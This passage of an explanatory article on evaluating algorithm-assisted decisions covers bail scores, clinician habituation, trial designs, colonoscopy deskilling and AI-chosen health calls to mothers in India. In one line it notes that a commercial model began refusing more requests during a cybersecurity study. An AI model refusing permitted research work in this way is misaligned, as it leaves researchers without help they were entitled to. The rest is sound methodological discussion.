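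Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the error rate. The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, and its total error rate for violent crime was significantly higher than the judge's. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

The finding on violent crime depends heavily on counting both kinds of error equally. Only about 5% of defendants committed a violent crime, and the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of them all, so most of those recommendations were bound to be false positives. By the same standard the judge, who required cash bail in a quarter of cases, might do worse than a rule of never requiring it. Most people would consider a violent attack worse than an unnecessary bail payment. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore let the user choose a weight ℓ for false positives:

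loss = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

With ℓ = 0.1, for instance, ten unnecessary bail decisions count as much as one missed offence. Imai and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion, that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless new crimes are given enough weight. Both papers use interim data from the same trial, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### How repeated advice changes people

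The judge in Dane County saw hundreds of scores, and people may treat the hundredth piece of advice differently from the first. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong. Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians who had been taught about AI, so training may not prevent this bias. Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people who have seen many unhelpful warnings begin to ignore useful ones too. With calibrated reliance, people learn to follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

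Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 yes/no decisions, and the model is right in 60 of them. A doctor who always follows the model gets 60 right, and one who never does gets 40. A doctor who follows it selectively, accepting 50 of the 60 correct recommendations and rejecting 30 of the 40 wrong ones, gets 80 right. The same model can therefore have very different effects depending on which recommendations its users follow.

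#### The share and order of assisted cases

A trial's design can influence how users adapt. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, note that the Dane County judge saw the PSA in only about half of the cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may disregard a score that is missing half the time, but rely on it if it comes with every case.

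In their treatment exposure model, a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it with probability

b + a × (share of earlier cases with advice)

where b is her initial willingness to follow advice and a is how strongly exposure affects it. Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.6, and following every recommendation would raise the rate of cash bail by 10 percentage points. A judge who always sees the score follows 80% of the recommendations she disagrees with, and cash bail rises by 8 points. A judge who sees it in half of her cases follows 50%, and it rises by 5. If two such judges each see the score in a random half of their cases, the trial finds 5 points. If one always sees it and the other never does, the trial finds 8, which is what the court would get by adopting the score.

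Other kinds of behaviour reverse the bias. A judge who can respond to only so many high-risk warnings might follow 40% of recommendations when she sees half the scores but only 30% when she sees them all. A trial that showed her half would measure a 4-point effect, but showing her every score would produce only a 3-point effect. A trial also overstates the effect if she loses trust in the score each time she sees it make a mistake, because she sees fewer mistakes when half the scores are hidden. This loss of trust requires her to learn the outcomes quickly, and a judge at a bail hearing usually doesn't.

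The order of assisted and unassisted cases matters in these models because the judge responds to the share of cases so far in which she had advice. If she has advice in her first five cases but not in the next five, that share is 100% after five cases and 50% after ten. After 200 cases, one more case hardly changes the share, so the effect of order fades while the effect of the overall share remains. If people instead respond mainly to recent cases, order matters throughout the trial.

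Imai and colleagues tested whether the assignment of earlier cases influenced later decisions and found no evidence of this. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but kept the share of cases with advice the same, so it could not detect whether that share influenced decisions. This is a strong objection, because a single judge who sees the score half the time provides no evidence about how that judge would decide when seeing it every time.

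Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate several judges. Changing how the advice was divided among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but barely at all for white men. A tenfold change can still be small if the effect is close to zero. Because the simulation relies on assumed behaviour, it shows that the bias is possible, but not that the real judge behaved this way.

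### Four effects of the same tool

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, published in July, define four effects that separate a tool's help on the current case from the influence of earlier cases. Suppose that the percentage of correct decisions a group of doctors makes in month six depends on their history with a tool:

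| Advice in earlier months | Advice in month six | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 74% |
| Yes | Yes | 71% |
| Yes | No | 68% |

Let Yₜ(0, 1) be the average outcome at time t for doctors who had no advice before but have it now, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The effects are:

| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | τₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0) | 71 − 70 = +1 |
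| Immediate | δₜ = Yₜ(0, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0) | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Habituation | Δₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 1) | 71 − 74 = −3 |
| Skilling | λₜ = Yₜ(1, 0) − Yₜ(0, 0) | 68 − 70 = −2 |

The global effect is the difference between always having the tool and never having it, which is usually what a hospital wants to know before buying. The immediate effect is what the tool does for someone who has never used it. The habituation effect is the change that comes from repeated use. The skilling effect is the effect of past use on decisions made without the tool, and a negative value means that doctors have lost skill.

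Adding the immediate and habituation effects gives the global effect, because Yₜ(0, 1) cancels out:

δₜ + Δₜ = [Yₜ(0, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0)] + [Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 1)] = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0) = τₜ

In the example, the global effect is +1, the sum of +4 and −3. A hospital that knew only this total might abandon the tool as nearly useless, but it would do better to find out why the 4-point benefit wears off. If the signs were reversed, the tool would do harm at first and improve with practice, and the hospital could train doctors on old cases before they used it on patients.

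The decomposition also helps explain changes over time. Suppose the global effect fell from +6 points in the first month to +1 in the sixth. Habituation accounts for 3 of the 5 points lost. The other 2 come from a fall in the immediate effect, from +6 to +4, that was not caused by using the tool. The patients may have changed, for example, or the doctors may have become more experienced and needed less help.

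A negative habituation effect could come from either automation bias or alert fatigue, which need opposite remedies. To tell them apart, Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users. They also propose a calculation that could help, dividing the effect on outcomes by the increase in agreement with the tool. Suppose first-time advice raises agreement by 8 percentage points and correct decisions by 4, a net gain of one correct decision for every two that change. If habituated doctors agree only 2 points more often than doctors without the tool and make 1 point more correct decisions, the gain per changed decision is the same. They are following good advice less often, which suggests alert fatigue. If they agree 20 points more often for the same 1-point gain, they are probably following bad advice too, which suggests automation bias. The calculation assumes that seeing a recommendation never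 makes anyone less likely to agree with it.

### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi extend the ordinary stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone starts without the system and adopts it at different times. Their stepped double wedge adds people who start with the system and lose it at different times, as well as people who always or never have it. With four periods, researchers randomise clinicians to eight schedules:

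| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | on | on | on | on |
| Never | off | off | off | off |
| Start in 2 | off | on | on | on |
| Start in 3 | off | off | on | on |
| Start in 4 | off | off | off | on |
| Stop in 2 | on | off | off | off |
| Stop in 3 | on | on | off | off |
| Stop in 4 | on | on | on | off |

In each period, the researchers then group clinicians by their history with the tool so far. In period 3, the "always" and "stop in 4" clinicians have had the tool throughout, and the "never" and "start in 4" clinicians have never had it. Comparing these two groups gives the global effect. The "start in 3" clinicians have the tool for the first time, so comparing them with those who have never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with those who have always had it gives the habituation effect. The "stop in 3" clinicians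 have just lost the tool, so comparing them with those who have never had it gives the skilling effect.

A double wedge estimates the global effect less precisely than a simple trial. With 80 clinicians, a simple trial that gave the tool to half of them throughout would compare 40 with 40 in every period. A double wedge with ten clinicians per schedule compares 20 with 20 in period 3 and 10 with 10 in period 4, when the confidence interval is twice as wide as in the simple trial. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case expected error. For four periods, their formula puts about 14 of the 80 clinicians in the "never" group, 12 in the "always" group and between 7 and 12 in each of the others.

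Wang and Baiocchi compare the double wedge with randomising single decisions, which is more precise but leaves each clinician with a mixed history of seeing and not seeing the advice. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and seeing its advice makes clinicians agree with it 10 percentage points more often at first and 30 points more often after constant use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, constant use would eventually raise correct decisions by 18 points, but a long trial that showed the advice at random half the time would estimate a rise of only 12. If alert fatigue made clinicians follow the advice less with use, the trial would overestimate the effect of constant use.

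A doctor's disagreement is often a sign that the tool has missed something, but this model assumes that the tool is just as accurate when the doctor disagrees with it as when she agrees. Under that assumption, relying more on any tool that does better than chance improves decisions. In practice, growing automation bias could therefore do harm.

Eliminating the bias is not always worth the loss of precision. In simulations of automation bias, the double wedge needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising decisions did when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Most trials are smaller. Researchers who care only about the global effect should usually assign each clinician to one arm for the whole trial. The double wedge suits researchers who need to know how the effect develops or whether skills suffer, and who can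 recruit enough people. It also assumes that clinicians do not influence one another and that the algorithm stays the same throughout.

So far, few researchers have examined repeated exposure. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026, with a median of 89 decision-makers making 28 decisions each. Only 51 (18.6%) addressed how the effect changes with repeated exposure or whether it persists after the advice stops. The count is approximate because an AI tool selected the papers and first classified them. One of the researchers then checked the classifications and changed the one for repeated exposure in 36 trials. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used invented cases, so participants may have had little time to form habits.

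### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

Concern about lost skill grew in August 2025, when Budzyń and colleagues published the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. In that study, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

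The study was observational, however, and had no group of doctors who never used AI over the same period, so anything else that changed in the clinics could have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused it in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

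A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
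|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The 36.3% may overstate any lasting gain in skill, because three of the seven less experienced doctors, who had started with the lowest detection rates, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In a comparison that allows for differences between doctors, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss is possible. Neither ratio adjusts for differences between patients.

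Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two studies differ because of timing. Budzyń and colleagues measured examinations without AI while the same doctors were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline could therefore be a temporary change in behaviour that disappears once the software is gone, such as searching less carefully because they are used to having help. This is plausible, but the Norwegian study can't establish it either, because normal learning could have hidden a loss of skill. All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones had on average about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first. A stepped double wedge could separate learning from loss of skill, because it compares doctors with different histories in the same months.

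## How can a system that decides who gets help be tested?

Unlike in a drug trial, whether a person gets help under an allocation policy depends on who else enrolled. If a charity can phone only 200 of 1,000 women, a woman's chance of a call depends on how she ranks against the other 999. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* why this dependence makes even large trials imprecise.

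One reason is that people in the same arm are linked. If a woman with a high score joins the arm, somebody else loses her call. Strictly speaking, an arm of 1,000 women therefore provides one observation of how the policy performs on a group, not 1,000 separate observations. This matters less in a large arm, because replacing a few women barely changes the score needed to get a call.

The bigger problem is that most people get the same allocation whichever policy the charity uses. If two policies each choose 200 women from the same 1,000, at least 600 get no call under either. These women add only noise to the comparison, which is a severe form of the dilution described earlier.

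Pooling the women who received no calls in both arms would reduce some of the noise, but it would also bias the result. If the algorithm selects women who have stopped listening to the charity's messages, the women it leaves out are mostly keen listeners, while those left out by another policy may not be.

### Does the help work, and does the algorithm choose well?

A trial can compare an algorithm's allocation with no help at all, or with the same amount of help allocated by a simpler rule. The two comparisons answer different questions. Suppose each arm has 1,000 women, the charity makes 200 calls in every arm except the first, and the outcome is the number of women who listen to its messages:

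| | No calls | Calls in order of enrolment | Calls chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| If calls help all women equally | 400 | 420 | 420 |
| If the algorithm finds the women whom calls help most | 400 | 420 | 440 |

The algorithm does better than no calls in both rows. In the first row, however, the charity could get the same result without it, and a trial whose only comparison arm received no calls would make the effect of the calls look like an effect of the algorithm. A charity deciding whether to start phoning people needs the comparison with no calls, while one that already phones people and is deciding whether to use a model to choose them needs the comparison with a simpler rule on the same budget.

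### Swapping people between arms

Mate and colleagues remove much of the noise by working out, after the trial, which people could have been in the other arm without changing who got help. Suppose there are two arms of four women, and the charity can make one call in each arm. In the algorithm arm, it phones the woman with the highest score, and in the queue arm, the woman who enrolled first.

| Woman | Arm | Score | Days enrolled | Called | Messages heard |
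|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Algorithm | 9 | 30 | Yes | 8 |
| B | Algorithm | 6 | 90 | No | 5 |
| C | Algorithm | 4 | 50 | No | 7 |
| D | Algorithm | 2 | 20 | No | 6 |
| E | Queue | 3 | 80 | Yes | 6 |
| F | Queue | 10 | 40 | No | 4 |
| G | Queue | 5 | 60 | No | 2 |
| H | Queue | 1 | 70 | No | 3 |

The women in the algorithm arm heard 26 messages and those in the queue arm heard 15. But much of this difference of 11 comes from C and D happening to be keener listeners than G and H, and none of the four got a call.

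To find out who can swap arms, the researchers note the cutoff in each, which is a score of 9 in one and 80 days in the other. B can't move because her 90 days would get her E's call, and F can't because her score of 10 would get her A's. A and E also stay in place, since they set the cutoffs. C, D, G and H can swap freely because they fall below both cutoffs and would get no call in either arm.

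There are six ways to put two of these four women in each arm. In all six, the charity would have phoned only A and E, so every woman would have heard the same number of messages as she actually did. The researchers therefore know the results of all six trials after running only one. The differences between the arms would have been 11, 5, 3, 3, 1 and −5 messages, an average of 3. Replacing the outcomes of C, D, G and H with their average of 4.5 gives the same answer more quickly, with totals of 22 and 19.

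The estimate remains unbiased because of how the possible trials fit together. There are 70 ways to divide eight women into two arms of four, and all were equally likely before the draw. The six above form a family, in that permitted swaps lead from any one of them to the other five and to no others. Each of the 70 belongs to exactly one family. Replacing every trial's result with its family's average leaves the average over all 70 unchanged, so the method doesn't favour either arm. It does remove the variation within families:

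variance of the raw estimate = variance of the family averages + average variance within families

The last term can't be negative, so swapping never makes the estimate less precise.

All this assumes no interference between women. If those who got calls encouraged their neighbours to listen, a swap could change outcomes even though the allocations stayed the same. When a policy is applied again every week, the researchers also have to check each woman against both cutoffs every week, and can average only over women who had the same sequence of calls.

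In simulations based on tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, one trial analysed by swapping was as precise as the average of 2 to 13 trials analysed in the ordinary way. The gain was largest when help was scarcest, because more people then get nothing under either policy. An older method gives more weight to people whose allocation is likely under the other policy. It did better than swapping when 3% of patients could get help, but worse than no correction when 25% could.

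### Comparing the people whom the policy would have chosen

Swapping gives a single estimate without a confidence interval. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler comparison that provides one. It requires an arm without help. The researchers run the algorithm on that arm as well, without acting on its output, and record whom it would have selected. They then calculate:

effect per call = average outcome of the women selected in the algorithm arm − average outcome of the women whom the algorithm would have selected in the no-call arm

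The comparison is fair because randomisation made the arms similar and the same rule is used to select women from each. It resembles the earlier analysis of discordant cases because the selected women are exactly those whose treatment differs between the arms.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 women, the charity phones 200 in one of them, and each call adds one week of listening on average. The number of weeks a woman listens has a standard deviation of 3. Averaged over the whole arm, the effect is only 0.2 weeks with a standard error of 0.13, which is 1.5 standard errors from zero and not significant. Comparing the 200 selected women with the 200 in the other arm who would have been selected gives an effect of 1 week with a standard error of 0.3, which is 3.3 standard errors from zero. In this simple case, if a policy helps a fraction α of people, comparing only the selected women multiplies the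 width of the confidence interval for the effect per person helped by √α. With α = 0.2, the interval is 45% as wide. In Boehmer and colleagues' simulations with that fraction, it was between 33% and 42% as wide.

The remaining difficulty is that the usual formulas for confidence intervals assume independent observations, and the selected women are not independent of one another. As the arms grow, though, the cutoff in each arm approaches the same fixed score, the one that separates the top 20% of the population from everyone else, and the estimate's chance errors approach a normal distribution. Boehmer and colleagues take this result from Imai and Li's work on finding subgroups, mentioned earlier. They calculate the standard error from the spread of outcomes among the selected women in each arm, minus a correction for the ranking. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.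 Without the correction, the calculation is the same as an ordinary test for the difference between two averages, and the interval is slightly wider than it needs to be.

In 1,000 simulated trials in each of three settings, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.5% to 94.7% of the time. The proof that the intervals are valid covers policies that allocate help once. For policies that allocate it week by week, the only evidence comes from simulation.

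The method is weaker when people near the cutoff have unusual outcomes, because a small difference between the cutoffs can then put several of them in one group and not the other. Boehmer and colleagues built an example to show this, in which the interval was about 20% wider than if they had compared whole arms.

A charity that can afford to phone everyone in one arm can choose the policy after the trial. It can rank both arms by any score, compare the top 200 in each, and repeat this for other scores and budgets. It can then test whether a complicated model beats a simple rule without another trial. But if it tries twenty rules and reports the best, chance will exaggerate that rule's effect, so it should name the rules in advance or confirm the best rule's effect on new data.

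### Phone calls to mothers in India

The most thorough use of these methods has been in a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian charity for maternal and child health. Its mMitra service phones pregnant women and new mothers each week with a recorded message of about a minute. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women personally to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to phone everyone.

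A system called SAHELI chooses whom to phone. Each week, it classes each woman as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. It uses her registration details, such as age, income and education, to predict how likely she is to move between these two states with and without a call. Researchers call this kind of model a restless bandit, after a gambler choosing between slot machines whose odds keep changing even when nobody plays them.

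The system then gives each woman a priority score, the Whittle index, which measures how much a call now would add to her later engagement. This score differs from her risk of dropping out. Suppose three women have stopped listening. A call would raise the first woman's chance of returning next week from 70% to 75%, the second's from 10% to 40%, and the third's from 5% to 6%. The third woman is at greatest risk, but a call would help the second most.

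#### 23,003 women and three ways to make calls

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a trial with arms for both of the questions above. They randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. In one, health workers phoned the women the algorithm chose. In another, they phoned women in order of enrolment (round robin). Each of these groups got about 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach about 20% of the women in the group. In the third, health workers phoned only women who asked for a call. All the women continued to receive the recorded messages, and the health workers did not know which group a woman was in.

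The outcome was the total drop in engagement. The researchers counted how many fewer women were engaged each week than at the start, and added up the weekly figures.

| | Algorithm | Round robin | No calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,668 | 7,668 | 7,667 |
| Engagement drops | 1,322 | 1,843 | 1,944 |
| Reduction compared with no calls | 32.0% (P = 0.044) | 5.2% (P = 0.740) | |

The algorithm prevented 622 drops compared with no calls. A woman who stops listening for five weeks counts as five drops, so 622 is not the number of women kept in the programme. In an average week, about 89 more women in the algorithm group were engaged than would have been without calls, or 1.2% of the group. Each call added about 0.4 weeks of engagement.

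Even the estimate of 622 drops prevented is uncertain, because its P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20 to 1,240. Mate and colleagues later applied their swapping method to the same data and estimated 815. They present this as a sign that the original analysis understated the benefit, but 815 lies well inside the original interval. The new estimate should be more precise, though they give no interval for it.

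The algorithm group had 28.3% fewer drops than the round robin group (P = 0.098). Mate and colleagues call this significant at a threshold of 0.1, but it is not significant at the usual 0.05. The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 more drops with the algorithm to 1,140 fewer. The algorithm differed significantly from no calls and round robin did not, but, as with subgroups, this does not show that the algorithm is better than round robin. The trial gives some reason to prefer the algorithm but is not conclusive.

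Round robin was also a weak comparison. In the first week, all of the algorithm's calls went to women who were not engaged, while 36% of round robin's calls went to women who were already listening. A clerk with a spreadsheet could avoid that waste by phoning only women who had stopped. This filter might account for some or all of the algorithm's advantage. A fourth arm that chose at random among women who had stopped listening would have shown how much the model adds.

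Mate and colleagues report that 31.2% of the disengaged women the algorithm chose to phone in the first week were engaged by week seven, compared with 13.7% of those chosen by round robin. However, the algorithm may have picked women who were more likely to return without a call. To rule this out, the researchers would have to find the women in the no-call group whom each rule would have chosen, and subtract their return rate from that rule's percentage.

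#### 9,000 women and two ways to train the model

The next trial compared two ways of training the model. In two-stage learning, developers train it to predict women's behaviour as accurately as possible and then calculate priorities from the predictions. In decision-focused learning, they train it so that the resulting choice of calls leads to the most engagement, as estimated from past data. With this second method, prediction errors matter little for women who would not be called anyway.

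*Case Study*, by Verma, Mate and colleagues, compared three groups of 3,000 women. A decision-focused system chose whom to call in one group, a two-stage system chose in another, and the third received no calls. Health workers phoned 300 women a week in each of the first two groups for six weeks, and the team followed all three groups for four more weeks. The no-call group had 1,765 engagement drops. The decision-focused group had 560 fewer, a reduction of about 31% (P = 0.024), and the two-stage group had 181 fewer, a reduction of 10% (P = 0.48).

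The decision-focused model was less accurate than the two-stage model across all the women, but it was better at finding those with the most to gain. Of the women it ranked highest, 41% were in this group, as judged from their behaviour during the trial, compared with 22% for the two-stage model.

These figures don't show that decision-focused learning is better, because they again rely on one result being significant and the other not, instead of comparing the two methods directly. The two methods differ by 379 drops. With arms of equal size, the standard error of that difference should be about the same as for the other comparisons, which gives a P value of about 0.13. The 560 is the advantage over no calls, although the 2026 summary by Verma and colleagues describes it as the advantage over the two-stage group.

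Verma and colleagues directly compared how listening changed around a call under the two policies. Women phoned under the decision-focused policy listened to 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after the call than in the two weeks before, compared with about 7 seconds more under the two-stage policy (P < 0.05). Randomisation does not make these two groups of women comparable, because each policy chose whom to phone. If a policy tends to pick women at a temporary low point, their listening will recover whether or not anyone phones.

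The design also made the policies hard to tell apart. With 1,800 calls for 3,000 women, each policy reached 60% of its group, so any two policies with that budget must share at least a third of their choices. Boehmer and colleagues attribute the large number of calls to the old method of analysis, which could detect an effect only if a large share of the group received calls.

They reanalysed the trial by comparing selected women with those who would have been selected. Over all six weeks of calls, the evidence of a benefit was borderline for the decision-focused policy and absent for the two-stage one. Decision-focused calls had a significant benefit among women selected in the first week, and also among those selected in the first two, three, four and five weeks. These five results include many of the same women, so they are closer to one finding than to five. They also favour early calls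 partly because women phoned in week one had longer to respond before the count ended. Still, the first-week result is significant and is backed by the proof, so it supports the claim that calling the women this policy ranks highest increases listening.

#### A first attempt to measure health

Listening is only a proxy for health, and in its next studies the team asked mothers what they knew and did. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, followed 60,464 women in two arms, one in which the decision-focused policy chose whom to call and one without calls.

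To estimate the effect on listening, the researchers compared women selected for a health worker's call in one arm with women who would have been selected in the other, whether or not the selected women answered. Being selected added 7.4 seconds of listening per message over the next 12 messages (P < 0.001). The comparison included only women who responded to the later survey, about half of those contacted, so randomisation does not fully protect the estimate from bias. It is still the strongest evidence in these studies that the calls increase listening.

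The analysis of the survey answers paired women who had answered the call with similar women in the no-call arm, then kept only the 218 pairs in which the treated woman had moved up in the ranking of listeners. This is selection after randomisation, which means choosing whom to analyse by something that happened after the draw. Some women listen more because they have become keener to learn, with or without a call. The analysis selected for such women in the call arm but not in the other, so it favoured the calls even if they had no effect. Even so, the difference in overall scores was not significant (P = 0.13).

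#### 34,453 women and 23 questions

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, with 34,453 women who enrolled in the last three months of 2023. As before, one arm had calls chosen by the decision-focused policy and one had no calls. Interviewers who did not know the assignments phoned the women between June and October 2024 and asked 23 questions about health and the programme.

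| | Algorithm arm | No-call arm |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Kept for the next step | 3,469 who answered the health worker's call | 4,495 |
| Gave birth after the scheduled call | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

The paper highlights three improvements among women who enrolled in October and November. The last row below comes from the same survey.

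| | No-call arm | Algorithm arm | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| "Correct" answer on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.00 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three results as statistically significant, though the one for iron does not meet the usual threshold. They go further in their 2026 summary, saying that greater engagement "translates directly" into better health behaviour. There are several reasons to doubt this.

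The most significant result was for birth weight. The researchers interpret it as better knowledge, but they scored an answer as correct only if the baby weighed 2.5 kilograms or more, so a mother who accurately reported 2.3 kilograms got no credit. Nearly every mother in both arms knew the weight, so the gap reflects the babies' weights, or at least the weights their mothers reported. Fewer underweight babies would be a much more important finding than better recall, and Dasgupta and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which the recorded messages themselves affected birth weight. But chance or a difference between the groups is a more likely explanation, because a cut of nearly a third in low birth weight is a lot to expect from one phone call, especially as women in the two arms were equally likely to have taken the recommended iron and calcium during pregnancy.

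If the calls affected none of the 23 answers and the answers were unrelated, there would still be a 69% chance of at least one P value below 0.05 and a 32% chance of at least two. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.002, which none of the results meets.

The choice of which women to include adds to the problem. Women who enrolled in December made up more than a third of the total, and among them there was no significant difference between the arms. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women already listened so much that further encouragement taught them little. That may be true, but it is easy to find a plausible reason for setting aside a group once its results are known.

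#### Who answers the phone

The most serious flaw, in the second row of the table of numbers, is that the researchers dropped the 23% of selected women in the algorithm arm who did not answer the health worker's call. Nobody made that call in the other arm, so they could not drop the women there who would have missed it.

Like the pupils who opened the AI tutor, women who answer a health worker's call may be keener to begin with, or they may be more likely to own their phone. Suppose the call has no effect, but 28% of women who would answer it take calcium and 13% of the others do. Calcium use would then be 28% in the algorithm arm, which includes only women who answered, and about 24.5% in the no-call arm, which includes both groups. The difference would account for 3.5 points of the 6.2-point gap in calcium use, and the remaining 2.7 points are less than one standard error.

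Dasgupta and colleagues recognised that the groups might no longer be comparable, and matched each treated woman with a woman in the no-call arm who had a similar Whittle index. Matching on the index can't correct this problem, because randomisation had already made the index similar among all the selected women in the two arms. The groups differed afterwards in whether the women pick up when a health worker phones, and two women with the same index can differ in that. The index also reduces all the model's information about a woman to one number, so women may have the same score for different reasons.

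The paper cites Boehmer and colleagues as having shown that this approach is valid. Their proof, however, covers a comparison of everyone selected with everyone who would have been selected, not one that drops people from one side for missing a call. Dasgupta and colleagues present the exclusion as an improvement because women who never spoke to a health worker dilute the effect. Excluding them does remove the dilution, but it also removes the comparability that randomisation had provided.

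#### An analysis that keeps the protection of randomisation

The researchers could have tried to survey all 4,495 selected women and their 4,495 counterparts in the other arm, or a random sample of each group, whether or not the women had answered a call. They could still have left out women who gave birth before the scheduled date of the call, since that rule applies equally to both arms. The difference between the groups would then be the effect of being selected for a call.

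To estimate the effect on women who spoke to a health worker, researchers could divide this difference by the share who answered. If selection raised calcium use by 3 percentage points and 77% of women answered, the effect on those who answered would be 3/0.77, or 3.9 percentage points. This method assumes that a missed call has no effect. It works because random assignment gives both groups about the same share of women who would answer, even though nobody can identify them in the no-call arm.

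Randomisation would still not prevent bias from missing answers. Of the women interviewers tried to reach, 47% completed the survey in one arm and 45% in the other. Although these rates are similar, a call that makes women more attached to the programme could also change which of them agree to an interview. Interviewers could have made extra attempts to reach a random sample of the women who did not respond, to see whether their answers differed.

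The trial would also have needed about 3,400 completed interviews with women per arm, at least four times as many as it obtained, to detect a rise in calcium use from 24% to 27% with 80% power. With fewer interviews, the team could have named calcium use as the single main outcome in advance and reported the result with its wide interval. They would also have needed a third arm, with the same number of calls but a simpler way of choosing whom to phone, to attribute any improvement to the algorithm rather than to the health workers.

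## How far does a result hold once the model, its users or the setting change?

A doctor can still learn from a drug trial that finished twenty years ago because a company can sell the same molecule for decades. Developers replace AI models much faster. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their last patients in July 2025 and published in June 2026, when a clinic reading their results would probably have been choosing between models newer than GPT-4o. Users also learn what a system is good at, and as AI spreads, ordinary practice in the comparison arm comes to include it.

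### Freezing the system or letting it update

Researchers can freeze the system for the length of the trial, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. The result then describes one particular combination of model, instructions, safety filters and interface. This makes the result easy to interpret, but that combination may no longer be on sale when the result appears, and participants miss any improvements released during the trial. The developer may also have to fix a fault, so SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for the protocols of medical AI trials, asks researchers to plan how they will handle updates.

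Researchers cannot always freeze a commercial model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how language models affect people's performance. One was preparing a cybersecurity study when they noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, and they could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewees' proposals include having providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and label every change.

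The alternative is to test the service as customers receive it, updates included. The estimand is then the effect of having the service over the months of the trial, which may be what a hospital wants to know, since it will receive updates too. Suppose the first version of a diagnostic tool raises the share of correct diagnoses by 4 percentage points, and the version that replaces it halfway through the trial raises it by 10. The estimated effect will be about 7 points, which is not the effect of either version.

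If the researchers know the date of the update, they can compare the arms separately before and after it. Both comparisons are randomised, but each uses only half the cases. The rise from 4 to 10 points may also have causes other than the update, such as habituation or a change in the mix of patients. To attribute the rise to the update, researchers would have to run both versions at the same time and randomise between them.

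Paskov and colleagues consider it worse for an update to reach only some participants than all of them, because people in the AI arm then receive different treatments from one another at the same time. If the provider updates its largest customers first, for instance, the average effect depends partly on the provider's release schedule.

### What an old trial can show about a new model

Developers who improve a model after its trial would like to know the new version's effect without running another trial. Chen and Oberst work out how much the old data can reveal. Their main example is an alarm that alerts staff when a patient's risk score exceeds a threshold t. The trial compares this alarm with no alarm. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which scores run from 0 to 100 and t is 60:

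| Risk score | Share of patients | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 50% | 98% | Not observed |
| 40 to 60 | 20% | 95% | Not observed |
| 60 to 80 | 20% | 90% | 91% |
| Above 80 | 10% | 70% | 80% |

Overall, 94.2% of patients survive with the alarm and 93.0% without it.

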